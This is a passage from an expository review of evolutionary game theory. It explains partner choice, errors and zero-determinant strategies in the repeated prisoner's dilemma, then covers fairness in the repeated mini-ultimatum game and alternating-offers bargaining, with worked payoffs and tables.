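In all these models, players can't leave a partner who defects. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, gave the automata a third option, which was to leave after any round and be matched at random with another player who had no partner. Pairs also broke up by chance with probability 1 − δ. Players learned nothing about a new partner's past, so defectors couldn't acquire a bad reputation.

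Leaving a partner might hurt cooperation because it lets defectors escape retaliation. If everyone cooperates in the first round, a mutant can defect, leave and do the same to its next partner. It earns b in every round, while the residents earn at most b − c. Therefore, no equilibrium can have everyone cooperating from the first round.

Graser and colleagues nevertheless found that the option to leave increased cooperation. They simulated populations of 100 with δ from 0.01 to 0.95 and a benefit-to-cost ratio from 1 to 6. Averaged over these combinations, cooperation was 42 per cent higher with the option than without it, and no combination had less cooperation. They warn against reading much into the exact figure, which would be larger if the ratios stopped at 5 and smaller if they went up to 7.

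When players can leave a partner, they can protect themselves by delaying cooperation. A strategy that might be called the cautious leaver defects in the first round, cooperates from the second round on, and leaves if its partner defects after the first round. A defector who loses a cautious leaver has to go through another first round of defection with its next partner. This is the same penalty as in the two-state strategy above, so it deters defection under the same condition, δ > c/(b − c).

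Leaving is a weak punishment when defectors are rare, because they easily find new victims. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, a rare AllD player in a very large population of cautious leavers averages 1.42 per round, while the residents average 1.8. If the residents punished defection by defecting for the rest of the game, as a cautious version of grim trigger does, AllD would average only 0.27.

When defectors are common, leaving becomes much more effective. Cautious leavers stay together and abandon AllD players, who then mostly meet each other, so partner choice creates assortment even though matching is random. In a population split evenly between cautious leavers and AllD, a cautious leaver spends about 84 per cent of its rounds with its own kind and earns 1.21 more per round than AllD. Under the same split, cautious grim trigger spends only 50 per cent of its rounds with its own kind and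 earns 0.72 more than AllD. The invasion barrier against AllD is about 1.2 per cent for the cautious leaver and 5.6 per cent for cautious grim trigger.

This assortment also slows indirect invasions. Both cautious strategies have the same neutral mutant, which defects once and then always cooperates. If this mutant takes over completely before AllD appears, nobody punishes, so the way of punishing no longer matters. But if AllD arrives earlier, the remaining cautious leavers resist it better than cautious grim triggers would, and the neutral mutant declines more. In a model with 40 individuals, δ = 0.8 and b = 3, more frequent mutation increased the time spent with the cautious leaver relative to cautious grim trigger, until mutation overwhelmed selection.

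The option to leave also provides a new path out of defection. A mutant that defects and then leaves is neutral among AllD players, since switching from one defecting partner to another doesn't change its payoff. If this mutant takes over, every partnership ends after one round unless both players want to stay. Cautious leavers can then invade without risk, because a defect-and-leave partner is gone before they cooperate. When two cautious leavers meet, they stay together and cooperate from the second round on.

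Unlike the path through suspicious TFT, this path has no minimum δ. Cooperation reached this way may not last, because when δ is below c/(b − c), a player does better by defecting against a cautious leaver in the second round and then leaving. But even at δ = 0.9, where the suspicious TFT path is also available, Graser and colleagues found that populations escaped from full defection sooner when players could leave.

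### Do mistakes restore stability?

The theorem assumes that players never make mistakes. Robert Boyd's result suggests that mistakes could keep cooperation from collapsing, because they give players accidental defections to punish, and a mutant that fails to punish can then be at a disadvantage. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin argued in 1990 that in endless games with very rare mistakes, evolutionary stability favours the most cooperative equilibria.

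In a finite population, however, mistakes must be frequent enough for selection to act on their effects. Suppose that a mistake exposes a mutant's failure to punish once in 1,000 rounds and lowers the mutant's payoff by one unit each time, an average disadvantage of 0.001 per round. With a selection strength of 0.1, in a population of 100 whose members earn 2 per round, the mutant takes over almost exactly as often as a neutral one. In a population of 100,000, it takes over only about a thousandth as often as a neutral one. Larger populations are therefore better at preserving responses that players rarely use. This can protect cooperation, but it can also protect defection if the mutants that would open a path to cooperation are at a slight disadvantage.

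Some responses matter only after two or more mistakes. If mistakes happen once in 1,000 rounds, two in a row happen about once in a million, and selection for the right response is correspondingly weaker. Graser and van Veelen (2024), in *Repeated prisoner's dilemmas with errors*, simulated automata that make mistakes and found that selection in these situations was often too weak to produce the best response. Many of the strategies that evolved therefore failed Boyd's condition, which requires the best response after every history.

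Mistakes also make cooperation harder to maintain. In Graser and van Veelen's simulations, cooperation and forgiveness both rose as mistakes became slightly more common, then fell as they became more frequent still. *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors* (Ioannou, 2013) let players misread their partner's move as well as make the wrong move themselves. As errors became more likely, simpler automata evolved that showed little reciprocal cooperation and little tolerance of defection.

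## When do extortionate, even-handed and generous strategies win?

Some strategies control how two players share the gains from cooperating, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who remembers only the last round can do this in an endless game. An extortionate player takes the larger share of any gains, while a generous player bears the larger share of any losses. Extortion works well against a single partner who adapts to it, but in an evolving population it succeeds only if the population is very small. Generous strategies do better in large populations, provided games are long.

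### How one player can fix the relation between two payoffs

The simplest case is a player who cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperates and with probability q after the partner defects. If the game never ends and the partner cooperates in a share y of all rounds, the player cooperates in a share

x = q + (p − q)y

In the donation game, the player averages by − cx and the partner averages bx − cy. Since x depends linearly on y, both payoffs do too. The partner's behaviour therefore only determines where the pair ends up on a straight line, and the player chooses the line by choosing p and q. For b = 3 and c = 1, these are examples of the three kinds:

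| Strategy | p | q | Payoffs with AllC (player, partner) | Payoffs with AllD (player, partner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 5/7 | 0 | 2.29, 1.14 | 0, 0 |
| Even-handed (TFT) | 1 | 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Generous | 1 | 2/7 | 2, 2 | −0.29, 0.86 |

The extortionate player always earns twice as much as the partner. The generous player always falls short of the cooperative payoff of 2 by twice as much as the partner does. In general, with a ratio χ (chi) above 1, an extortionate strategy enforces

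player's payoff − P = χ(partner's payoff − P)

and a generous strategy enforces the same equation with R in place of P. An even-handed strategy has χ = 1. Press and Dyson called all strategies that enforce a linear relation zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant that equals zero in their proof.

For other payoffs, the player may also need to consider its own last move. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, by Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, gives a short proof that such strategies work. In an endless game, a player switches from cooperation to defection as often as from defection to cooperation. If the player makes the probability of switching depend linearly on the two payoffs of the last round, this balance implies a linear relation between the average payoffs.

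Press and Dyson's example of extortion uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the partner, and 0 after mutual defection. Its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the partner's. A partner who always cooperates earns about 1.91, while the extortioner earns 3.73.

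The partner still does best by cooperating, because the two payoffs rise together. Press and Dyson simulated a partner that changed strategy in small steps to raise its payoff against an extortioner with χ = 5. In every run, the partner ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59, while the extortioner scored 3.94. They also proved that a longer memory would not help the partner.

### What changes when the game can end

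In an endless game, the first move has no effect on the averages. When δ is below 1, it has a weight of 1 − δ. If p₀ is the probability of cooperating in the first round, and x and y weight each round by the chance of reaching it, the player's line becomes

x = (1 − δ)p₀ + δ[q + (p − q)y]

To keep earning twice as much as the partner, the extortioner in the table needs x = 5y/7. It must therefore defect in the first round and after every defection, and δp must equal 5/7. As δ falls from 1 to 0.9, p rises from 0.71 to 0.79. At δ = 5/7, p reaches 1. In shorter games, where δ is lower, the player can't reward cooperation strongly enough to enforce the relation. The generous player has the same minimum δ, but must cooperate in the first round and forgive fewer defections as δ falls.

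Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, derived the minimum δ for any prisoner's dilemma in which steady cooperation beats taking turns. In the donation game, a ratio of χ requires

δ ≥ (b + χc)/(c + χb)

Milder ratios require longer games, with the minimum δ falling towards c/b as χ grows and rising to 1 as χ approaches 1. For general payoffs, extortionate and generous strategies exist only if δ is above both (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). The first is also the threshold at which TFT withstands AllD. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ must be above 1/2 for any such strategy to exist. A ratio of 3 requires a δ of at least 9/13 (about 0.69).

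Equalizers, which hold the partner's payoff constant, exist even when δ equals the larger of these two thresholds. They can start by cooperating or defecting, but the first move affects the payoff they enforce. For example, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, an equalizer with p ≈ 0.67 and q = 0.3 gives every partner 1.11 if it cooperates first and 0.81 if it defects first.

No strategy can guarantee equal payoffs if the game can end. To avoid falling behind AllD, a strategy would have to defect from the start. But then it would get ahead of an AllC partner in the first round, and AllC would never catch up because it never defects.

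TFT comes closest. It falls behind AllD only in the first round, so the gap per round is

(1 − δ)(T − S)

Over the whole game, the expected gap is always T − S. TFT is slightly generous in a finite game because it cooperates first. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, TFT gets −0.1 against AllD, which is 2.1 below the cooperative payoff, while AllD gets 0.3, which is 1.7 below. The ratio of these shortfalls, 1.24, is the lowest that any generous strategy can enforce at this δ. Suspicious TFT, which defects first, is the extortionate counterpart with the same ratio.

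| δ | Lowest enforceable ratio (χ) | TFT's gap per round against AllD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.24 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.04 |

*Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) finds that the more often players misread each other's moves, the higher δ must be for zero-determinant strategies to exist.

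### Partners and rivals

Two broader classes, partners and rivals, include many strategies that don't enforce an exact line. In *Partners or rivals?*, Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015) define a partner strategy as one that never defects first and never lets the other player earn R or more unless both earn exactly R. A competitive strategy, or rival, never earns less than the other player. AllD and extortioners are rivals, while TFT and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) are partners if δ is high enough.

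TFT is a partner strategy if δ is above both thresholds that protect it against AllD and the alternating mutant. WSLS needs δ to be above both (T − R)/(R − P) and (T − R)/(T − S). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, TFT needs δ above 2/3. The first condition for WSLS requires δ above 1, so WSLS is never a partner strategy in that game.

A higher δ makes it easier to be a partner and harder to be a rival. For example, a player might defect until the other player cooperates once, and then cooperate forever. The first player gets ahead in one round, but the other can then exploit it in every later round, and there are δ/(1 − δ) of these on average. This strategy is a rival if δ is at most 1/2, because the expected losses then never exceed the initial lead, but it isn't a rival if δ is larger.

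When the game can end, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a partner has to cooperate in the first round, which allows AllD to earn more than the partner does.

### Why extortion needs a small population

An extortioner does well as long as it meets other strategies. But if extortion spreads, extortioners increasingly meet one another. In an endless donation game, two players can each earn twice as much as the other only if both earn nothing. The extortionate and generous strategies in the first table earn these payoffs:

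| Average payoff per round to… | against extortionate | against generous |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 0 | 1.33 |
| Generous | 0.67 | 2 |

An extortioner always earns more than a generous opponent, but a generous player earns more than an extortioner would against either type of opponent. In a very large population, generosity therefore spreads from any mixture of the two strategies.

In a small population, mixed encounters carry more weight, which helps the extortioner as it helped AllD against TFT. With N individuals, the generous players' lead in average payoff is

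2(N − 3)/[3(N − 1)]

whatever the mixture. It is −0.67 when N is 2, zero when N is 3, and 0.52 when N is 10.

In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) studied extortion in evolving populations playing infinitely repeated donation games with b = 3 and c = 1. When only AllD and WSLS were available, populations of every size mostly defected. Adding an extortioner with χ = 2 allowed WSLS to prevail in large populations. Extortioners earn the same as AllD when the two meet, so they can spread among defectors by drift. WSLS can then replace the extortioners because it earns more than they do when N is above 1 + χ, which is 3 here. TFT similarly helped populations escape defection.

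Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund then let mutants use any memory-one strategy and simulated 10 million mutants at each population size. Extortion was more common than chance would predict only in very small populations, up to about 10 individuals. As population size increased, strategies resembling WSLS took over and average payoffs rose. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, likewise found that extortion in large populations is a temporary step from selfish to generous strategies.

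Extortion can last in larger populations if extortioners never play one another. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated 80 hosts, each of which played against its own 25 symbionts. When both species evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times as fast, the hosts evolved to extort them and received more than 90 per cent of the gains. Evolving slowly helped the hosts because a quick switch to AllD to exploit cooperative symbionts would have removed the symbionts' reason to cooperate.

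### How generous can a strategy afford to be?

A generous strategy loses every encounter in which cooperation is incomplete, so too much generosity invites exploitation. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated the limit for endless donation games. They call a resident strategy robust if no mutant can replace it with a probability above 1/N under weak selection. A generous strategy is robust if

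χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1)

(Stewart and Plotkin define χ the other way up, so their own formula is the inverse.)

The limit follows from the earlier condition for a selected takeover. The most dangerous mutants cooperate fully with each other and earn R. Suppose such a mutant earns s less than R against a resident, so that the resident earns χs less than R. The condition weights the mutant's loss by 2N − 1 and the resident's by N + 1. The resident is safe if its weighted loss is no larger than the mutant's. In a large population, the limit is 2 because, as in the one-third law, mutants meet residents about twice as often as residents meet mutants.

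Although Stewart and Plotkin assume an endless game, this argument needs only the linear relation and the fact that no pair can average more than R per player. Both can hold when δ is below 1, but δ must then be high enough for a player to enforce a permitted ratio. These are the limits for b = 3 and c = 1:

| Population size (N) | Highest robust ratio (χ) | Defections forgiven at that ratio in an endless game | Minimum δ for a robust generous strategy |
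|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 11% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 24% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.97 | 28% | 0.72 |
| Very large | 2 | 29% | 0.71 |

Larger populations can sustain more generosity, and in shorter games. The minimum in the last row corresponds to 3.5 expected rounds. Below that minimum, every enforceable generous ratio is above 2, so this argument no longer guarantees that a strategy will withstand all mutants. The strategy may still withstand particular mutants, such as AllD.

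When N is above 2, robust generous strategies can also invade. Stewart and Plotkin proved that selection favours their takeover of any zero-determinant strategy that doesn't fully cooperate with its own kind. In simulations with N = 100, populations that started with extortion evolved towards generosity. When mutants could use any memory-one strategy, extortioners were common and generous strategies nearly absent in the smallest populations, but the reverse was true in large ones. Large populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. The region near those strategies is a very small part of the space of possible strategies, so populations weren't necessarily generous most of the time. AllC can still drift in, since robustness rules out only takeovers that selection favours.

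The two teams disagree somewhat about which cooperative strategy does best. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund emphasize WSLS, while Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that selection favours to replace it. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund kept selection strength, w, at 100 when they allowed all memory-one strategies, whereas Stewart and Plotkin kept w times the population size, N, at 100, so selection weakened as the population grew. In further simulations with populations of 2 to 1,000, Stewart and Plotkin found that the winner depended on N, the mutation rate and the available strategies. Defectors did best in the smallest populations, and WSLS and generous strategies did best in larger ones.

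Without discounting, a single strategy can suit both small and large populations. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search that found strategies with a memory of three rounds that are both partners and rivals. According to the paper, they are robust at every population size and benefit-to-cost ratio. Such strategies can't exist when δ is below 1.

The evolutionary simulations by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund and by Stewart and Plotkin all used endless games, so they don't show which strategies prevail in short ones. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak provide some evidence by simulating memory-one strategies with discounting. Their standard case had 50 individuals, 200 expected rounds, b = 3 and c = 1. They varied the population from 2 to 64 and the expected length from 1 to 1,000 rounds. Large populations and long games favoured partners, while small populations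 and short games favoured rivals. In the shortest games, where δ is no higher than c/b, no partner strategy exists. Because the simulations changed one quantity at a time, they don't show how much longer games would have to be to favour partners in a small population.

### Games with more than two players

Generosity becomes harder to sustain as more players take part in each game. In *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) studied endless public goods games, in which each player decides whether to contribute to something that benefits the whole group. They compared AllC, AllD, a form of TFT that cooperates in proportion to the others' cooperation, an extortionate strategy and a generous one. The generous strategy was the most common in groups of fewer than 6 players, while more selfish strategies did best in larger groups.

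A generous player can control only the average payoff of all the other players, so it has less effect on any one of them in a larger group. In this study, a generous player fell short of the full-cooperation payoff by 1.25 times as much as the others did on average. If one member of a group of size g defects and the rest are generous, the defector's shortfall is 1 − 0.2(g − 1) times that of a generous player. This is 0.8 in a pair and zero in a group of 6. In a group of 8 it is −0.4, so the defector earns more than it would under full cooperation.

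*Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (Govaert and Cao, 2019) showed that, in games that can end, a minimum discount factor δ also exists with more than two players. This minimum depends on the payoff relation a player wants to enforce and on how much single-round payoffs vary. Whether extortionate, generous or equalizer strategies exist at all depends on the group size and on how likely the player is to cooperate in the first round.

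## When does repeated dealing make an equal split stable?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, copying a partner's last move protects cooperation if δ is high enough. In bargaining, the same habit can encourage poor offers. If someone refuses a poor offer once and then gives in, making poor offers becomes profitable, and more so the more rounds follow.

### The ultimatum game and its two-choice version

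In the ultimatum game, an offerer proposes how to divide one unit of a resource, such as money or food, and an accepter takes the proposed share or refuses it. If the accepter refuses, both get nothing. A self-interested accepter would take any positive amount, so a self-interested offerer would offer as little as possible. These plans form the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is best at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches.

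Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, showed that evolution need not lead to an equal split. They applied the replicator equation to a single-round game over 40 units, where an equal split would be 20 units each, with separate large populations of offerers and accepters. When all strategies started out equally common, offerers ended up offering 9 units. The offer was 7 units if a few individuals in both populations kept choosing at random, at the same rate. It fell to 1 unit if offerers chose at random much more often than accepters.

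The mini-ultimatum game reduces the choice to two shares, high (h) and low (l). The high share is usually half, and the examples below use h = 0.5 and l = 0.05. Each cell gives the offerer's payoff first.

| | Accepter demands high | Accepter demands low |
|---|---|---|
| Offerer offers high | 1 − h, h | 1 − h, h |
| Offerer offers low | 0, 0 | 1 − l, l |

A high offer satisfies either demand, so an accepter who would have settled for less still gets h. A low offer succeeds only if the accepter demands low. In a single round, low offers therefore pay if the share of accepters who demand low is above

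(1 − h)/(1 − l)

or about 53 per cent in the example.

If every offer and every demand is high, nobody gains by switching. But an accepter who switches to a low demand earns just as much as the others, so low demands can spread by chance until offerers earn more by offering less. If every offer and every demand is low, anyone who switches loses. Gale and colleagues studied a single-round game with the same structure and found that high offers could survive constant random experimentation only if accepters experimented about six times as much as offerers. Repetition can remove the tie between high and low demands, because an accepter who demands little in one round may be offered little in the next.

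### Strategies for offerers and accepters

In Mandal and colleagues' model, the same offerer and accepter play the mini-ultimatum game repeatedly, in fixed roles. Both move at the same time, so the accepter sets a demand without seeing the current offer. Offerers and accepters belong to separate populations, which are infinitely large in the first half of the study.

Each role has four strategies. A fair player always chooses high, and an unfair player always chooses low. A complier opens high and then copies the other player's last move, while an anti-complier opens high and then does the opposite. If the offerer and the accepter are each fair or a complier, they split equally in every round.

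These are the average payoffs per round at δ = 0.9, again with the offerer's first:

| | Fair accepter | Complier accepter | Unfair accepter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair offerer | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Complier offerer | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.905, 0.095 |
| Unfair offerer | 0, 0 | 0.855, 0.045 | 0.95, 0.05 |

A complier in the role of offerer gives half only as long as the accepter insists on it, and takes advantage of anyone who asks for less. In the role of accepter, a complier asks for half only as long as the offerer gives it.

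Stability also needs a new definition, because mutants can appear among offerers, among accepters or in both populations. *Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) reviews several definitions for games with separate roles. Mandal and colleagues use one by Ross Cressman, under which a pair of strategies is stable if, whenever the populations' mix of strategies differs slightly from that pair, selection favours the resident strategy in at least one of the two populations. If only offerers have mutated, every accepter still uses the resident strategy, so the resident offerers must do strictly better than the mutants. The same holds for accepters if only they have mutated.

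### Why longer games undermine complier accepters

Suppose unfair mutants enter both roles in a population of complier offerers and complier accepters. An unfair accepter gets h in the first round, but the complier offerer then copies the low demand, so the accepter gets only l from the second round on. A complier accepter gets h in every round and is therefore ahead by δ(h − l), so complier accepters withstand unfair accepters at every δ.

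The offerers' side depends on δ. An unfair offerer gets nothing in the first round, because the complier accepter opens with a high demand. The accepter then copies the low offer, so the unfair offerer gets 1 − l in every later round. Its average is δ(1 − l), compared with 1 − h for a complier offerer. The complier offerer does better only if

δ < δc = (1 − h)/(1 − l)

For h = 0.5 and l = 0.05, the critical value δc is about 0.526, or 2.1 expected rounds. An unfair offerer averages 0.285 at δ = 0.3 and 0.855 at δ = 0.9, while a complier offerer averages 0.5 in both cases.

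The formula is the same as the one for the break-even point in the single-round game, where a low offer had to succeed with more than 53 per cent of accepters. In the repeated game, a low offer has to succeed in rounds that carry more than 53 per cent of the total weight. The rounds after the first have a combined weight of δ.

Raising the low share, l, makes unfairness less tempting and raises the critical value, δc. When l is 0.25, δc is 0.667, which corresponds to 3 expected rounds. When l is 0.4, δc is 0.833, which corresponds to 6. If the high share is half, δc is always above one half, so complier accepters are safe from unfair offerers in any game that lasts two rounds or fewer on average.

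The complier accepter and TFT follow the same rule, but δ has opposite effects in the two games. A higher δ gives more weight to the rounds after the first. This hurts AllD against TFT, because AllD gains only in the first round and TFT punishes it from then on. An unfair offerer benefits from a higher δ because the complier accepter responds to unfair offers with a low demand, which lets the offerer gain in every round from the second on.

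### Why an accepter who never gives in does better

A fair accepter refuses low offers in every round, so an unfair offerer earns nothing from it, while a complier offerer earns 1 − h. Fair accepters also earn δ(h − l) more from complier offerers than unfair accepters do. Mandal and colleagues therefore find that complier offerers paired with fair accepters withstand the all-unfair pair at every δ.

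Both strategies in this pair are necessary. If the offerers were fair rather than compliers, they would offer half regardless of the accepter's demand, and accepters who asked for less would earn as much as those who asked for half, as in the single-round game. Complier offerers break this tie by giving less to accepters who ask for less. The incentive to demand half vanishes as δ approaches zero, because a low demand has consequences only if there is another round.

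Longer games thus make the combination of complier offerers and fair accepters more robust, even though they weaken complier accepters. The table shows how common each kind of accepter must be before complier offerers earn more than unfair ones, if all other accepters are unfair:

| δ | Fair accepters needed | Complier accepters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 39% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 90% |
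| 0.7 | 21% | No share is enough |
| 0.9 | 8% | No share is enough |

Fair accepters also need a smaller share of compliers to spread as δ rises. They earn more than unfair accepters if at least 27 per cent of offerers are compliers when δ = 0.3, but only 11 per cent when δ = 0.9. Whether longer games help or hurt fairness therefore depends on which types of accepter are present.

### Ties, drift and the stability of unfairness

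The all-unfair pair is stable against every fair pair at every δ. Among unfair accepters, a fair offerer gives away h − l in every round, and a complier offerer gives it away in the first round. Among unfair offerers, a fair accepter gets nothing, and a complier accepter loses l in the first round. Repetition can therefore preserve fairness in an infinite population, but a few mutants can't establish it, just as a few cooperators can't invade AllD in the prisoner's dilemma.

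Two other unfair pairs divide unequally from the second round on. One is an unfair offerer with a complier accepter, and the other is a complier offerer with an unfair accepter. Mandal and colleagues report that no fair pair is an ESS against either of them at any δ. Their test requires a strict advantage and counts every tie as a failure, even a tie between two copies of the same strategy, so the result is less bad for fairness than it sounds.

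For example, complier offerers with fair accepters fail the test against complier offerers with unfair accepters. The offerers are the same in both pairs, so they tie. But the fair accepters earn strictly more than the unfair ones, so selection would remove the unfair accepters. Likewise, when both pairs have complier accepters, unfair offerers can replace complier offerers only above δc, although the fair pair formally fails the test below δc too.

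One of the ties lets unfair strategies invade indirectly, much as AllD can invade TFT through AllC. Complier accepters and fair accepters both demand half from a complier offerer in every round, so complier accepters can spread by drift. Once their share of the accepters exceeds δc/δ, unfair offerers earn more than complier offerers. Unfair accepters can then replace the complier accepters, because they don't lose payoff by refusing in the first round.

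Below δc, unfair offerers cannot invade this way, because they lose even if all accepters are compliers. Above δc, they can invade only after drift raises compliers to 88 per cent of accepters at δ = 0.6, 70 per cent at δ = 0.75 and 58 per cent at δ = 0.9. A higher δ therefore makes this invasion easier, whereas in the donation game it raised the share of AllC that AllD needed to invade.

Fairness can also be lost below δc. When all accepters demand half, fair offerers and complier offerers earn the same, so fair offerers may take over by drift. Unfair accepters can then drift in too, and unfair offerers follow.

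The tests for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) compare one resident pair with one mutant pair at a time. If all four strategies are available in both roles, every fair pair ties with some alternative, and only the all-unfair pair is strictly stable. The ESS results therefore don't show how often a population would be fair in the long run. Mandal and colleagues examine that question separately for finite populations.

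### How much depends on the rules of the model

The critical value doesn't depend on limiting the offerer to four strategies. Against a complier accepter, no strategy can beat both always offering high and always offering low. An offerer who alternates, for instance, repeatedly loses from the accepter's return to high demands without benefiting from the low ones.

The choice of accepter strategies matters much more. Reactive accepters can give in after one low offer or never, but they can't count. An accepter who refuses k low offers in a row before giving in would hold an unfair offerer to an average of δᵏ(1 − l). With h = 0.5 and l = 0.05, the critical value then rises as follows:

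| Low offers refused before giving in | Critical δ | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (complier) | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 16 |

The threshold is only about two rounds because the complier gives in quickly. A more stubborn accepter can protect an equal split in much longer games, and the fair accepter is the limiting case.

The fixed opening moves also matter. Mandal and colleagues assume that every complier opens high, which excludes an offerer who opens low and then copies the accepter's demands. Among unfair accepters, such an offerer always offers low and earns the same as an unfair offerer, so it can spread by drift. If it becomes common, fair accepters can invade, because they get nothing in the first round but h in every later one, when the offerer copies their high demand.

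Offerers who open low and then copy are the counterpart of suspicious TFT, which opens a path out of mutual defection. Fair accepters gain only if the share of these offerers exceeds l/(δh). In the example, this threshold is 33 per cent at δ = 0.3 and 11 per cent at δ = 0.9. Adding this one strategy means that unfairness is no longer strictly stable, and it is easier to escape in longer games.

Simultaneous moves are a less natural assumption, because in the ordinary ultimatum game the accepter sees the offer before answering. A complier accepter who copied the current offer would accept a low share from the first round on, so unfair offerers would earn 1 − l in every round and do better than complier offerers at every δ. Short games have an advantage only because the accepter commits to a high demand before seeing the first offer. Fair accepters don't need this protection, because they refuse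 low offers whether or not they see them first.

In *Stochastic ultimatum game*, Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026) modelled accepters who respond to the current offer. The offerer owns a renewable resource, and each agreement uses some of it. Strategies can depend on whether the resource is plentiful or depleted. They simulated populations of 10 to 100 in each role, with δ from 0.1 to 0.99. When the resource recovered quickly, fairness stayed high and hardly varied with δ.

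When the resource recovered slowly, it could become plentiful again only after a refusal. Low offers met by high demands were common while the resource was depleted, and equal division was common once it had recovered. In large populations, fairness was lowest at intermediate values of δ. Patra and colleagues changed both the order of moves and what the players were dividing, so their results don't isolate the effect of either. But they show that the harm from longer games doesn't occur in all repeated bargaining.

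The model explains how repeated dealing can sustain a demanding accepter, but it also assumes that the accepter demands half. The argument for complier offerers and fair accepters works for any high share h between l and 1. If h were 0.7, offerers would still prefer the remaining 0.3 to nothing, and accepters would still lose by asking for less.

### Bargaining over a single prize

An equal split can also emerge without being assumed in advance when players bargain over a single prize and go on to another round only if they haven't yet agreed. *Perfect equilibria in a negotiation model* distinguishes this kind of bargaining, where payoffs depend only on the agreement, from a repeated game, where every round produces its own payoffs. The buyer and seller of a house are bargaining over a single prize, while an employer and employee who renegotiate wages every year are playing something like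 a repeated game.

The simplest way to add rounds of this kind is to let an offerer try again after a refusal. In *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (2014), the same two players continue in the same roles with probability r after each refusal, and the game ends once the accepter agrees. An accepter who refuses gives up the current offer for a chance of a better one, and loses less on average by doing so when r is high.

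In alternating-offers bargaining, a player who rejects an offer makes the next one. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) found that this game has only one subgame-perfect division. The discount factor δ reflects how much the players lose by delay, either because they are impatient or because negotiations might break down.

Suppose that whoever makes a proposal can secure a share v. A player who refuses will make the next proposal and get v one round later, which is worth δv now. The first proposer must therefore offer δv to reach an agreement, and keeps 1 − δv. Since this must equal v,

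v = 1/(1 + δ)

The other player gets δ/(1 + δ), and the two agree at once. If δ is zero, the first proposer takes everything, as in the ultimatum game. That share falls to 67 per cent at δ = 0.5, 53 per cent at δ = 0.9 and just over 50 per cent at δ = 0.99.

A higher δ promotes equality in this game because it weakens the first proposer's only advantage, which is that the other player loses time by refusing an offer. In the repeated mini-ultimatum game, the offerer keeps that role in every round, and a refusal destroys that round's prize. A high δ there makes future prizes more valuable, including those an unfair offerer expects to win from an accepter who gives in.

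*Repeated bargaining* combines features of both games. New prizes keep arriving, and a randomly chosen player proposes a split. If the other player refuses, the two take turns making offers over the disputed prize, and any prizes that arrive in the meantime disappear. In the only equilibrium in which behaviour doesn't depend on past rounds, the players agree in every period.

Alternating offers lead to an equal split only if both players lose about the same from delay. If the first proposer has discount factor δ₁ and the other player δ₂, Rubinstein gives the first proposer's share as (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). With δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, the first proposer gets 71 per cent. If each player instead loses a fixed amount per round of delay, the first proposer gets the whole prize whenever they lose less per round than the other player.

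Rubinstein's solution assumes that players reason about every possible continuation. In *Evolutionary stability in alternating-offers bargaining games*, Binmore, Piccione and Samuelson (1998) asked whether evolution would lead to a similar division. They used a modified form of neutral stability in which a simpler strategy replaces a more complex one if both earn the same payoff. Their measure of complexity makes weaker assumptions than the one used for complexity costs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which counts the states of an automaton.

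Binmore and colleagues proved that if a strategy is stable in this sense, two players who use it agree immediately, and neither would wait one round to get the other's share. This second property limits how unequal the division can be. If one player gets s and the other 1 − s, then s must be at least δ(1 − s), and 1 − s must be at least δs. Together these conditions give

δ/(1 + δ) ≤ s ≤ 1/(1 + δ)

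Each player's share lies between the two shares in Rubinstein's solution. When the discount factor δ is 0.5, each player can get anything from a third to two thirds of the prize. At δ = 0.9, the range narrows to between 47 and 53 per cent, and it shrinks to an equal split as δ approaches 1. The result also holds when money comes in indivisible units, even though the game can then have additional subgame-perfect equilibria.

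## Does an equal split last in small and large populations?

In an infinite population whose members make and accept unfair offers, a few fair mutants always earn less than the residents and die out. In a finite population, chance can carry such mutants to a majority. It can also remove an equal split that selection would protect, so the long-run level of fairness depends on how easily a population enters and leaves each state.

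### Fair offers in a single round

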